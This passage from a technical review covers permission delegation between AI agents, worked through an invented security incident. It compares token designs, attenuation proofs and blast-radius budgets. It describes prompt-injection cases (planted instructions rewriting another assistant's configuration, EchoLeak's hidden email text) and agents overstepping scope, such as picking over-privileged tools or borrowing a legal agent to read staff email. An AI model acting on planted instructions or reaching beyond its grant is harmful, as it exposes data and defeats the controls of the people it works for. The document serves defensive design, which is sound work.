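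The sub-agent can add a caveat because it has s₄, the key for the next step. To remove the last caveat, it would have to present s₃, which isn't in the token and can't be worked out from s₄. Changing an earlier caveat would alter every signature after it. Adding "machine is W-71" would make the token useless, because all caveats must hold at once and no machine is both W-17 and W-71.

The table has two time limits because the last one only restricts when the sub-agent can send an isolation order. Without the third caveat, which limits how long the order lasts, the sub-agent could send an open-ended order at 14:34 and leave W-17 offline for days.

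A caveat can also require fresh proof from another service. For example, the triage agent could require a statement from the finance system that no payment is due from W-17 in the next half hour. The endpoint service would only check that the proof was present and genuine, so it wouldn't need any information about payments.

The protection works only if the sub-agent hasn't seen the triage agent's own token. If that token appears in a shared log, the sub-agent can use it and avoid the restrictions. A macaroon is also a *bearer token*, so anyone with a copy can use it unless a caveat ties it to a particular user or machine. And the mathematics doesn't prevent the triage agent from choosing the wrong restriction. If it writes W-71 by mistake, the token authorises the isolation of W-71.

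Because the check needs *K*, only the endpoint service can verify its macaroons. *Biscuits*, a later design, use public-key signatures, which require a private key to make but which anyone can check with the matching public key. Each block of restrictions contains the public key for the next block, and the token's holder has the matching private key. The holder can sign one more block but can't replace the last one, because the token doesn't contain the private key that signed it. Prakash's *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, uses Biscuits for chains with several handoffs and an ordinary signed token for a single call.

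Biscuits hold their rules in a small logic language called Datalog. According to *InterSAGE* (2026), which proposes a rival format, every service that checks an AIP chain must therefore run a Datalog engine. A service checking InterSAGE's format only has to verify signatures and compare permission lists. That is simpler to run, although a logic language can express conditions that a list can't.

### Tests on chains of agents

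In the largest test of narrowing between agents, Poddar, Fulkerson and Siddique checked 5,400 generated delegation chains using cA2A, an add-on to the agent protocol A2A. Wei and Xiong (2026) summarise their technical report in *Access Control for Agentic AI*. cA2A also rejected credentials replayed within a chain and chains spliced together from different ones. Verification took about 0.22 milliseconds per handoff in the test environment.

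At that speed, the two handoffs for W-17 would take less than half a millisecond, so the delay from the cryptography is no reason to leave it out. Generated chains are good for finding errors in a checking program, but they don't show whether a live triage agent would request sensible limits. Wei and Xiong also note that cA2A doesn't tie the chain to the state of the task. If the triage agent closed the W-17 case at 14:20, the sub-agent's credential could still work until it expired.

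A valid signature doesn't guarantee that scope narrows with each delegation. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which the scope widened along a chain because the system didn't enforce narrowing. A second experiment showed that when several agents share a signing key, an authorised go-between that holds the key can produce evidence that looks as genuine as anyone else's. A macaroon avoids this problem as long as the root key never leaves the service.

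Most commercial services don't accept macaroons, so a company would need a go-between that does. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes one, a broker of about 160 lines of Python. A person's login produces the first token, the broker issues a narrower one at each handoff, and every tool call passes through the broker. In four attack scenarios, including a stolen token and a compromised sub-agent, the broker stopped attacks that succeeded in an ordinary agent system. The result is encouraging for so little code, but four scenarios are a small test, especially for a system built to stop those threats. The broker must also be able to reach every tool, which makes it the most valuable target in the company, although it contains no language model that a planted instruction could mislead.

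### Revocation, offline use and audit

| Means | Revocation | Handoff without contacting the issuer | What an auditor finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared account | Changing the key cuts off every agent | Yes, by copying the key | One name for all agents |
| Impersonation | The issuer cancels the token or lets it expire | No | The triage agent's name only |
| Token Exchange | Cancelling the old token may leave the new one working | No | The recorded actors, if the record is true |
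| Macaroon | Refusing the identifier cancels all tokens made from it | Yes, but only the target service can check the result | The restrictions, but not who added them |
| Biscuit | Every checking service needs a current list of cancelled tokens | Yes, and any service with the public key can check it | The restrictions, with names only if the design adds them |
| Asking the holder | The holder stops accepting requests | Yes, because no authority moves | The sub-agent's name; the reason is in the task messages |

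Token Exchange creates no lasting link between the old and new tokens. An installation can pass cancellations along, but the standard doesn't require it. With macaroons, one cancellation can affect too many tokens. If the endpoint service refuses "response-88", it cancels the sub-agent's token for W-17, the triage agent's token and every other token made from the same original. To stop only one branch of these tokens, the company can rely on short lifetimes or require fresh proof with each request. Birgisson and colleagues suggest that macaroons take so little computation that they can be made to last only seconds.

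Each party can sign its own handoff, which improves audit records. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), another design for agent permissions, the delegating agent signs every field of the new token. The verifier works back from the last token to the first. At each step, it checks that the signature is valid, that the permissions were narrowed and that nobody has revoked the token. Separate rules set which types of agent may delegate to which, and how long a chain may become. The verifier needs up-to-date revocation data for the whole chain, so some of the benefit of working offline is lost.

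Token Exchange with a strict policy is probably enough for the invented company, because its single authorization server handles every handoff and can refuse any request for a wider scope. South likewise judges that current OAuth methods work well inside one organisation when agents act while the user is present, but may be inadequate when agents work across organisations or long after the request. Restrictable tokens become more attractive in those cases, or if an attack might disable the authorization server when the triage agent needs it.

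### The agent protocols and the standards drafts

Two open protocols carry much of the traffic between agents and tools. According to *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026), the Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets an agent call a tool, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent ask another to do work without seeing how the other does it. A2A therefore suits the arrangement in which the triage agent asks a holder to do the work. The Agentic AI Foundation has governed both protocols since August 2026.

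MCP began without any authentication. According to Wei and Xiong, its July 2026 specification treats a tool server as an OAuth resource server, which accepts tokens issued elsewhere. Deployed servers are well behind the specification. Wei and Xiong cite a May 2026 measurement of 7,973 MCP servers reachable over the internet, about 41% of which offered tools without authentication. The researchers who made the measurement tested 119 of the servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one. These results give little reason to assume that tool servers inside companies are better protected, although they may be.

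A sound token may still go no further than the tool server. To isolate W-17, the tool server has to log in to the endpoint service, and South wrote in October 2025 that MCP hadn't fully standardised this second login. Developers often wrote their own. If the tool server uses one powerful account for everybody, the endpoint service doesn't receive the restriction to W-17, so only the tool server can enforce it.

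A2A reached version 1.0.0 in March 2026 and 1.0.1 in May. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) criticises both A2A and MCP for not specifying what happens when an agent needs authority it doesn't have. An A2A agent can pause a task and mark it as needing authorisation, but the credential has to come from outside the protocol. Each agent has an *Agent Card*, which lists its skills and login requirements. A signed card helps the triage agent confirm which sub-agent it has reached, but doesn't limit the authority the triage agent then hands over.

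*A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis of the A2A protocol, found a more serious gap in longer chains. A2A doesn't show who started the chain or which agents a request has passed through, so a service asked for a credential can't tell that a request about W-17 began with the security manager. An agent in the middle can also keep a credential it forwards and reuse it later. To prevent this, *A2ABreak* recommends credentials that work at only one service and only for a sender who proves it holds a particular key.

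Several Internet-Drafts submitted to the IETF propose repairs. Anyone may submit these working documents, which lapse after six months unless renewed. Some of the drafts would improve the record of delegation. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to describe acting parties across several types of token. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) offers six formats, which differ in how much of the chain a service sees and whether it can verify the chain cryptographically.

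Other drafts narrow the token itself. Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, adapts the signed tokens that OAuth systems already use so that any holder can restrict them offline but not expand them. The March version of this draft expired on 17 September. Asor (2026), in *Agent Delegation Chain*, links tokens in a chain, one per handoff, and intends it to converge with Niyikiza's approach. Hassan (2026), in *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents*, has the verifier check every link and reject the whole chain if any link widens the scope or extends the expiry time. None of these drafts is a standard yet. Macaroons, published twelve years ago, have no formal standard either, and Madden (2024) lists this among the reasons not to use them.

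## How permissions are narrowed at each handoff

A restrictable token lets the triage agent pass on authority over W-17 only, but doesn't require it to. *Attenuation* (passing on a smaller scope than one holds) is more dependable if software outside the agents works out the smaller scope at every handoff. It also requires a definite grant of authority to narrow. Surapani and colleagues distinguish implicit delegation, in which a system infers an agent's authority from an instruction such as "isolate W-17", from explicit delegation, which produces something a program can check, such as a token or a recorded policy decision.

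Muruaga's *Agentic Principal Chain* describes explicit delegation through a chain of principals, which are people or agents that can hold authority. The chain starts with a person and follows the task from one agent to the next. A signed record travels with the task and lists each agent's scope, the actions taken so far and a budget for the whole job. Software outside the agents' AI models keeps this record and narrows the scope at each handoff, so an agent can't rewrite its own limits.

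### Combining two scopes

Muruaga's scope, S = (R, A, D, X), lists resources, actions, data classes and forbidden combinations of actions. Two scopes combine as follows:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The intersection (∩) keeps a resource, action or data class only if both scopes include it, and the union (∪) keeps a forbidden combination if either scope forbids it. As a result, none of the four parts can increase authority at a handoff.

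At each handoff, the software combines the scope of the agent giving the task (the *parent*) with the scope that the company has set for the role of the agent receiving it (the *child*):

S(child) = S(parent) ⊓ S(child's role)

The order of the restrictions doesn't matter, and applying the same one twice changes nothing. For W-17, the chain might look like this:

| Part of the scope | Security manager | Triage agent | Isolation sub-agent, by role | Isolation sub-agent, for this task |
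|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | All machines, records and accounts | All machines and records, ordinary accounts | All machines and their records | W-17 and its records |
| Actions | Read, isolate, release, disable, send outside | Read, isolate, release, disable | Read, isolate, release | Read, isolate, release |
| Data classes | System logs, inventory, staff files | System logs, inventory | Inventory | Inventory |
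| Forbidden combinations | Read with send outside | Read with send outside | Read with send outside | Read with send outside |

The forbidden combination stays on the list at every handoff, although it has no effect after the first because none of the agents can send anything outside.

The role removes the sub-agent's power over accounts but still covers all 1,260 machines. W-17 appears only in the last column, where the permissions are also intersected with limits written for this task. Muruaga puts such limits in an *intent specification*, written in advance by whoever starts the session. It lists the permitted resources and actions, and any resources that are off limits regardless of other permissions. The software rejects a specification that exceeds the scope, and the model can't change the specification later.

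The specification can also state which actions apply to which resources. Otherwise, every permitted action applies to every permitted resource. For example, if a task is to isolate W-17 and read a file server's records, a scope that lists the machines and actions separately also lets the agent isolate the file server.

A fixed specification works for W-17 because the alert includes the machine's name, so the company could fill in the specification automatically. But if the evidence at 14:20 points to a second workstation, W-23, the agents can't access it until somebody authorises a new session. Writing "any workstation" at the start would avoid the delay but remove most of the narrowing.

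The formula doesn't include time, so time limits need a separate rule. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a reference design for systems of agents, requires a child agent's authority to end no later than its parent's.

### The delegation budget

Scope limits which machines an agent may isolate but not how many. An agent with permission to isolate any workstation could cut off all 1,200, one after another. Muruaga therefore adds a *delegation budget* with six ceilings, which limit the number of handoffs, total blast radius, irreversible effects, data sensitivity, the mixing of actions across domains, and computing cost. The software sets these ceilings when the session begins, and a handoff can lower them but never raise them.

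Blast radius means how much can be harmed if an action is wrong or an agent is compromised. To count it, Muruaga gives each resource *r* a rating between 0 and 1, by default

blast(r) = 0.4 × reach + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity

where reach reflects how many people and systems depend on the resource. In Muruaga's illustrations, a production database scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 on the three factors, for a rating of 0.88. One person's calendar entry gets 0.14.

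These ratings are rough. They apply to resources rather than to actions, so reading a file server's records uses as much of the budget as disconnecting the server. The company also assigns them when it installs the system, so W-17 would have the same rating at midnight as at 14:30, when the finance team needs it to send payments.

An agent's *maximal blast radius* is then the set of resources that it could still affect:

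BR(p) = R(p) ∩ { r : blast(r) ≤ ceiling(p) − spent(p) }

Here R(p) is the list of resources in agent *p*'s scope. A resource belongs to the set if it is on that list and its rating does not exceed the remaining budget.

### Why the blast radius cannot grow along a chain

Muruaga proves that a child's maximal blast radius always lies inside its parent's. The proof takes five steps:

1. The child's list of resources is an intersection with the parent's list, so it contains nothing new.
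2. The child's ceiling is no higher than the parent's.
3. The child starts with everything its parent has spent already counted against it, so its own spent amount is at least as large.
4. A ceiling that is no higher, minus an amount that is no smaller, leaves no more than the parent has left.
5. Any resource within the child's reach is therefore on the parent's list and fits the parent's remaining budget, so the parent could reach it too.

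The same argument applies at every later handoff. An attacker who takes over the isolation sub-agent can do damage only within that sub-agent's scope and remaining budget.

Suppose the invented company rates each workstation 0.02 and a file server 0.25, and gives every agent in the chain the same ceiling of 0.30. The evidence from W-17 leads to two more infected workstations, and the isolation sub-agent cuts off all three. That uses 0.06 and leaves 0.24. The file server is now out of reach, even though it is in the sub-agent's scope. The triage agent then hands the server to a new sub-agent:

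| Agent | Ceiling | Already spent | Left | File server, rated 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage agent | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.24 | Refused |
| New sub-agent that inherits the spending | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.24 | Refused |
| New sub-agent that starts from zero | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | Allowed |

In the last row, the child can do something its parent can't, so the triage agent has exceeded its own ceiling by delegating. It could do so again with another new sub-agent. To prevent this, whatever the parent has already used must also count against the child's ceiling. *The Agent Operating System* prevents the same problem by limiting the child's budget to whatever the parent has left. Both rules are simple when one agent acts at a time, but agents that use their budgets simultaneously also need a shared count.

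Releasing a workstation does not restore any of the budget, so fifteen isolations use it up even if fourteen were false alarms and those machines are back online. Isolating the three workstations and the file server would use 0.31, which exceeds the budget, so one of the four has to stay connected. If the agents isolate the workstations first, the server stays connected, even though it may be the machine that most needs protection. Muruaga's rules suspend the work when an action would exceed a ceiling, and an analyst at the company could then decide about the server.

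The maximal blast radius can also overstate the total damage the agents could do, because it includes every target that would fit the remaining budget on its own. With 0.24 left, it includes all 1,200 workstations, but the agents can isolate only twelve more.

A budget for one incident doesn't limit the total across incidents. Wei and Xiong point out that somebody who splits a goal into *n* tasks receives *n* budgets. An attacker who sets off ten false alerts could therefore get 150 workstations cut off. Wei and Xiong propose keeping a running total for the person or organisation at the start of all the chains.

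### Kinds of delegation and what other proofs assume

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, treat delegation as a contract with terms that a program checks each time an agent asks for access. They describe six types, applied here to W-17:

| Type | What the isolation sub-agent receives |
|---|---|
| Full | Everything the triage agent may do |
| Scoped | Permission to isolate and release W-17 only |
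| Conditional | Permission that applies only while the alert is open |
| Depth-bounded | Permission to pass the task on a fixed number of times, or not at all |
| Temporal | Permission that ends at 14:35 |
| Group | Permission that needs approval from, say, two of three analysts |

A handoff can combine several types of delegation. The task message for W-17 was scoped and temporal, and its depth was zero because it barred the sub-agent from passing the task on. Full delegation is the only type that involves no attenuation.

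Ibrahim and Li prove that their system gives an agent access to a resource only if some person has that access, an unbroken chain of valid delegations connects that person to the agent, and the agent has an active session in a scope that covers the resource. If the company removes every such combination, the agent loses access. The proof assumes that the system treats people and agents as separate types, that every chain starts with a person who already has the permission, and that permissions inherited from a folder or group work the same way for agents as for people. It also assumes that the delegation rules don't clash with names in the existing permission system or create circular definitions.

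This result keeps an agent within the permissions of the person at the start of the chain, but not necessarily within those of its parent agent. Suppose the security manager may isolate any machine, the triage agent's session covers only workstations, and the isolation sub-agent's session covers all machines. All three conditions then hold for a database server, so the sub-agent may isolate it although the triage agent may not. Ibrahim and Li want scopes to narrow along the chain, but they leave the rules for comparing scopes to whoever writes the company's policy.

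Wei and Xiong prove a result closer to Muruaga's. They define authority by *effects*, such as reading a record, disclosing it to a named recipient or changing a machine's state. A grant lists the permitted effects and adds conditions, such as prior approval, a time limit or a restriction on which sources may fill in a missing detail. A child's grant is narrower than, or equal to, its parent's if it adds no effects, drops no conditions and has time and usage limits that are at least as strict.

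According to one theorem, delegation cannot expand authority. If each grant is no broader than the one before it, the last is no broader than the first. An *enforcement point*, which is software outside the model, checks each action against the grant that comes with it and allows or refuses the action before it runs. No chain of handoffs can then lead to a permitted effect outside the original grant.

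Narrowing permissions is mathematically simple, and most of the difficulty lies in meeting the assumptions. Every credential must carry a valid signature and contain the actual conditions on its use. Every action must pass through an enforcement point that can check those conditions. If the endpoint service can check only for permission to isolate machines, it will accept an order to isolate W-71 even if the agents narrowed the grant to W-17.

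The theorem also covers only the effects that are described to the enforcement point. If W-17 shares a printer with the rest of the office, isolating the workstation cuts everyone off from the printer, but the endpoint service's description of "isolate" may not mention this. Wei and Xiong call such a description an *effect contract*. They have to assume separately that it lists everything the action can do, and they acknowledge that nobody can prove this for services whose inner workings are hidden.

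### Not widening is different from fitting the task

Muruaga's proof and Wei and Xiong's both still hold if every agent in the chain may isolate all 1,260 machines, because equal scopes don't break the rule against widening. Muruaga notes that the bound may stay the same along the whole chain, and offers an optional default that multiplies the blast-radius ceiling by 0.7 at each handoff. If the security manager's ceiling is 0.30, the triage agent's would be 0.21 and the isolation sub-agent's 0.147, enough to isolate seven workstations. Neither agent could isolate the file server. But the default tightens the limit according to the length of the chain, which has little to do with what the task needs. After five handoffs, an agent could isolate only two workstations, even if its job was to isolate ten.

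Whether a permission is excessive depends on the task. *SkillScope* (2026), a study of the reusable instructions and code that agents load for particular jobs, points out that the same action can be legitimate for one request and excessive for another. Wei and Xiong propose two measures of the fit:

footprint ratio = granted effects that the agent used ÷ all granted effects

over-grant index = granted effects that the task did not need ÷ all effects either granted or needed

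Leaving aside read access, the isolation sub-agent's role gives it two effects, isolate and release, on each of 1,260 machines, for a total of 2,520. The task uses two of these, so the footprint ratio is about 0.08% and the over-grant index is 0.999. If the grant covered only W-17, the ratio would be 100% and the index would be 0. Both measures count a spare laptop and a database server equally, so a small improvement in the score could correspond to a large change in risk. Wei and Xiong haven't yet tested the measures at scale.

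Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, argues that least privilege for each task isn't achievable at scale, because organisations set permissions by role and change them slowly, whereas assignments can change every hour. This is a good objection to rewriting the company's permission policy after every alert, but a weaker one to short-lived tokens or checks on each action, which don't require a new policy. Kanchi's own experiments, which include a simulated queue of security incidents, used a check on each action to stop agents from acting on each other's work while their underlying permissions stayed broad. The check didn't stop an agent from harming another through actions on the incident assigned to it, so even a well-fitted scope doesn't prevent every kind of harm.

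### Deciding which scope is narrower

Attenuation requires checking whether one scope lies inside another. This is easy for a list of machines, since W-17 is one of the company's workstations. For other resources, designers have to write rules for comparing each kind of scope. *The Agent Operating System* gives the example that reading one customer's case is narrower than reading all support records. A program can't work that out from the wording.

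Sometimes neither of two permissions is narrower than the other. For example, neither "isolate W-17 for 30 minutes" nor "block unknown programs on W-17 for eight hours" contains the other. Similarly, the finance department's workstations and the workstations on the second floor may overlap without either group containing the other. A program that narrows scopes can still take the intersection of those groups, which is the finance workstations on the second floor. But it can't decide which of two unlike permissions to give the sub-agent.

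This happens fairly often with real permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for their online services. For each task, Xu looked for minimal grants, which are sufficient for the task but contain no smaller sufficient grant. With Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach Microsoft's cloud services, between 29.8% and 33.3% of tasks had several minimal grants, none contained in another. Google's figure was 3.2%. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so these rates don't measure how often a working agent would face the problem.

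One Google task was to read basic information about a project in BigQuery, a data-analysis service. Of the two minimal grants for this task, one allows 286 operations, 144 of which change something, and the other allows 565, 61 of which do. The better choice depends on whether the company worries more about an agent seeing too much or changing too much. A single risk score can hide that choice. Microsoft gives the same privilege level to two permissions for managing company devices, although one reaches 598 operations and the other 2,177.

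Xu observes that a system that never expands authority still has to choose which permissions to grant at the start, and recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. That is sensible for a permission the company sets up once, but probably too slow during an attack.

### Letting a model choose the scope

The triage agent writes the task, so it could also choose the scope. Zhou and Zhang describe two systems that work roughly this way. One, by El Helou and colleagues, issues a token with the permissions whose meaning best matches the task. The other, CAPMAS, makes a similar match and puts the result in a macaroon. A macaroon's cryptography stops later agents from expanding the scope, but it can't correct a scope that was poorly chosen at the start.

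Models are not especially good at this choice. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) introduced ToolPrivBench, a set of test scenarios in which an agent can finish its job with either a weaker or a stronger tool. Agents commonly chose the stronger tool when the weaker one was enough, and did so more often after a temporary failure. This is worrying in security response, where an agent might block the whole office network instead of trying again if the endpoint service timed out on W-17. Prompt instructions helped only to a limited extent after a failure, but further training to prefer weaker tools substantially reduced the problem.

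Telling the model how powerful each tool is also helps. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) ran all 544 ToolPrivBench scenarios on eight models. Adding this information to the tool descriptions cut choices of over-privileged tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, or half. Irrelevant information in the same format did not reduce them. For most of the models, though, the main effect was that the agent tried the standard tools before turning to a stronger one.

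Xu tested the choice of permissions more directly by giving six frontier models tasks with a list of sufficient grants, some larger than necessary, and asking them to pick the one that gave the least additional authority. Over 1,708 decisions, they picked a minimal grant 99.0% of the time, but the one with the fewest operations only 74.1% of the time. In 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's risk measures and better on at least one. The models were also inconsistent. In a separate test where every option was a minimal grant, Xu gave a model each choice five times, with some randomness in the output, and it picked the same grant all five times in 73.7% of cases.

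The 99% result suggests that current models rarely choose broader permissions than a task requires when every option on the list is sufficient. A working agent usually has no such list and has to write the request itself, so it could request too little access or name a permission that doesn't exist.

For a task as simple as isolating W-17, the company can avoid most of this. Ordinary software could keep a template for "isolate one workstation" with the actions and maximum duration already set, and copy the machine's inventory number from the alert. The model would then only decide whether to use the template. Templates work less well for investigation, because the agent doesn't know in advance which records will matter.

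Zhou and Zhang argue that least privilege should begin earlier, with the choice of plan. To find out whether W-17 is infected, the evidence sub-agent could read the machine's records inside the company or copy the machine's whole disk to an outside analysis service. Permissions that cover only what the second plan needs are still excessive if the first plan would have answered the question. Zhou and Zhang want an agent to look for an adequate plan within its existing authority, and to ask for more authority only if it finds none.

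They also suggest authorising a limited exploration first. The evidence sub-agent would start with permission to read only W-17's records. If those records pointed to W-23, the triage agent would grant access to that machine's records too, provided its own scope included them. If it didn't, *The Agent Operating System* would require a new grant from an independent authority, because a parent agent can't delegate permissions it doesn't have.

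## How a delegation chain widens privilege by accident

*Privilege widening* means that an agent in a chain can do more than the person or agent that started the chain authorised. This can happen without an attacker, such as when an engineer grants a permission that allows more than the task needs because the product offers no other, or when an agent interprets a vague instruction as broadly as possible. The proofs about narrowing don't help here, because the permission that reaches the endpoint service isn't the one the company meant to grant.

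At least seven causes could widen privilege by accident in the W-17 incident. Product manuals and real incidents support some of them, while others rest mainly on argument and invented scenarios.

### Product permissions that cover every machine

The task is to isolate W-17, but the company can write a permission that narrow only if its endpoint product supports one.

In Microsoft's product, a program isolates a machine by sending a request with the machine's identifier, a comment and the type of isolation. *Isolate machine*, Microsoft's manual page for this request, lists one permission in two forms. With the delegated form, the program acts for a signed-in user, who must have access to that machine through a *device group*. With the application form, which Microsoft describes for background services, no user is involved, and the page states no device-group limit. An isolation sub-agent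 that works day and night would probably use the application form, and could then apparently isolate all 1,260 machines.

A Microsoft customer, pwahlmueller (2024), had the same problem with a related permission. In *Defender for Endpoint permission for part of Devices*, a post on Microsoft's community forum, pwahlmueller asked how to restrict an automation that was supposed to flag only certain Windows 10 machines but had permission to flag any machine. pwahlmueller concluded that a narrower permission probably wasn't possible. This is one user's experience from two years ago, but it is consistent with the manual.

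Microsoft's other limits offer little protection here. The service accepts 100 isolation requests a minute and 1,500 an hour, so a faulty loop could disconnect the whole invented company in about 13 minutes. The request also has no field for an end time, so other software has to enforce "for 30 minutes" by sending a release order at 14:35.

CrowdStrike's permission is broad in a different way. *API Scopes* lists "read" and "write" access for each type of resource, including hosts, the company's term for machines. A program needs write access to isolate a host, and it can submit a whole list of hosts at once. The same access lets it hide a host from the security console, which CrowdStrike says stops detection reports until someone unhides the host. According to CrowdStrike's *Hosts*, which documents tools for AI assistants, write access also covers the tags that can determine a host's security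 policies. TheHive Project, which makes case-management software for security teams, includes suppressing detections among the actions that write access allows.

A sub-agent with permission to isolate W-17 could therefore silence alerts from another machine. CrowdStrike's instructions for these actions don't describe a way to restrict write access to specific hosts, although the product may offer one elsewhere.

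Excess permission of this kind leaves no trace until an agent uses it. Even then, the endpoint log contains only an ordinary request from an agent with the right permission. To detect the problem, the company has to compare the log with the task messages. If the log shows that an agent isolated W-71 but no task mentioned W-71, something went wrong.

A reply on the forum suggested a partial fix, giving the automation a delegated identity with access to one device group. Microsoft lets administrators define these groups by name, tag or domain. A group containing only the workstations would protect the 60 servers but still leave 1,200 machines within reach. If the group depends on tags, the sub-agent must not be able to edit them. To narrow the permission to W-17 alone, the company would need a broker that holds the broad permission and checks every request against the current task.

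### Credentials, tools and memory copied from the parent

When one program starts another, the new program normally receives a copy of the first one's environment, a set of values that often includes passwords and keys. Suppose the triage agent's software starts the evidence sub-agent this way. The sub-agent's task is to collect W-17's records, but it also receives the key for disabling accounts, which nobody decided to grant it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners list unintended role inheritance as one way an agent ends up with more access than it needs.

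Tools can spread the same way if the software offers every new agent the full list. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an agent that retrieves material for a summary and shouldn't inherit the power to change anything. Memory is easier to overlook. If an analyst pasted a password into a conversation with the triage agent, every sub-agent that starts with a copy of that conversation has the password too. Removing credentials from the program's settings wouldn't remove the password from those copies.

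Agents may also share the files that configure them. *Control the Chain, Secure the System* (Kolhe, 2026) describes a demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger in which several coding assistants worked in the same folder. One assistant, following planted instructions, could rewrite another's configuration so that the second ran an attacker's code the next time someone used it. The attack was deliberate, but it depended on an ordinary setup in which the assistants could edit each other's files.

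Kolhe's article needs some care as evidence. It describes an experiment in which a financial assistant bought ten shares that its user had not requested, but it explains the purchase in two ways. In one passage, a malicious research agent hid the order in its reply and the financial assistant carried it out. In another, the research agent had inherited the buying tool, which would be a different fault. Kolhe also says that 97% of non-human identities have excessive privileges, but gives no source. Kolhe works for Okta, which sells identity software and so has an interest in a high number.

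At the invented company, a call made in the triage agent's name but missing from that agent's own records would be a sign that its key had been copied. The remedy is to start each sub-agent with an empty environment and give it only the task message and the tools for its role. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, recommends a task token tied to the running agent and to whoever started the job. The agent's software exchanges this token for short-lived credentials, each limited to one resource and action, and keeps those credentials out of the text the model reads.

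Surapani and colleagues would also apply least privilege to the details of each call. The evidence sub-agent might have only a log-search tool, and software would reject any search that didn't specify W-17. The software could then remove sensitive fields from the results before passing them to the model.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy named this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a lightly altered true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write in a system folder because it kept usage statistics in it. The company's billing records were in the same folder.

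Users could choose a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user entered the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission, which was valid. The compiler used its own authority to write statistics and should have used the user's to write the debugging output, but it couldn't specify which authority the operating system should check.

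In the W-17 incident, the deputy could be the isolation sub-agent. Suppose a help-desk technician, who is allowed to add notes to a case but not to isolate machines, writes, "The file server is slow too. Can you take it offline?" The triage agent treats this as part of the response and passes the request on. If the isolation sub-agent has its own permission to isolate any machine, the endpoint service accepts the order and the file server goes offline. The technician meant no harm, but has caused an action they weren't allowed to take.

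The endpoint log lists the sub-agent but not the technician. The six agencies warn that records like this look legitimate and delay detection. An investigator would have to work back through the task messages to find the note.

According to Surapani and colleagues, AI agents make the confused deputy problem harder in three ways. A model's decision depends on its prompt and can vary from run to run. Authority comes from several people, agents and services instead of two parties. The request may be buried in an email or document, whereas the user in Hardy's example typed a file name into a field meant for one.

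Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, a reference that identifies a resource and grants the right to use it. The technician has no capability for the file server, so they would have none to pass to the triage agent. Surapani and colleagues agree that this design eliminates the confused deputy problem, but none of the agent frameworks they reviewed applied it all the way from the person to the final tool.

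A simpler fix is to send the requester's identity with the request and refuse the request unless both the requester and the agent have permission. In security response, this could block actions that should go ahead. An employee who reports a ransom note on a screen has no authority to isolate the machine, yet the triage agent should act on the report. The company could treat such messages only as evidence and allow an isolation only when a condition approved by the security manager is met, such as an alert from that machine. Software can check for the alert, but it can't check how far the technician's note influenced the model's choice.

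Hardy's story is a real example, and current products supply others. Kolhe describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot disclosed in 2025, in which text hidden in an email could make the assistant send out company data. That case involved deliberate exploitation. The agencies' examples are invented. In one, an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because it can write to any file, even though the insider isn't in the IT group that has this privilege.

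### Limits that disappear between handoffs

A chain can also exceed its authority even when every participant was entitled to make its request. An agent may shorten or reword the task at each handoff. Surapani and colleagues call the result the *transitive delegation problem*, in which the final action comes from an authenticated agent but is no longer clearly connected to what the person authorised.

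Suppose the invented company adds a firewall sub-agent and lets the isolation sub-agent give it tasks:

| Handoff | Instruction | What has disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Security manager to triage agent | After one weak alert, isolate the workstation for up to 30 minutes | Nothing |
| Triage agent to isolation sub-agent | Isolate W-17, possible intrusion | The time limit |
| Isolation sub-agent to firewall sub-agent | Block W-17's network address, machine compromised | The doubt about the intrusion and the restriction to isolation |

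Each instruction looks like a reasonable version of the one before. But many office networks reassign addresses, so by the next morning the firewall may be blocking a laptop in the accounts department that now has W-17's old address. The firewall log contains only a valid request from a known agent. Someone would have to reconstruct the chain from the messages to discover that the manager had authorised isolating a different machine, and only for half an hour.

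Surapani and colleagues found this gap in the access controls that Amazon, Google and Microsoft provide for agents in their cloud services. A service that receives a request through these controls gets the agent's identity, but not the limits set by the person the agent works for. The claim that such gaps cause harm in longer chains rests mostly on argument so far. The review doesn't measure how often such harm occurs, and it describes the favoured remedies as an intuition shared by a few early sources.

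One remedy is an *authorization envelope* that would list the permitted operations, objects, recipients and period. Like Muruaga's signed record, it would travel with the task. The firewall would check each request against the envelope and ignore the last agent's wording. It would reject a request to block W-17's address because the manager authorised only isolation.

This works well for limits that a program can check, such as "up to 30 minutes", but "until the machine is safe" still requires somebody's judgment.

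### Agents that nobody planned to involve

A sub-agent that lacks a permission may look for another agent that has it. Suppose the evidence sub-agent is checking whether the malicious link reached W-17 by email. It has no access to mailboxes, but the company's directory of agents includes one that the legal department uses in court cases to search all staff email. The evidence sub-agent asks this legal agent for every message containing the link. The legal agent returns forty messages, some of them confidential, and the evidence sub-agent puts them in the case file.

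The security manager never authorised anyone to read staff email during this incident. The legal agent's log records a normal search, and the case file contains the messages with no explanation of how they got there.

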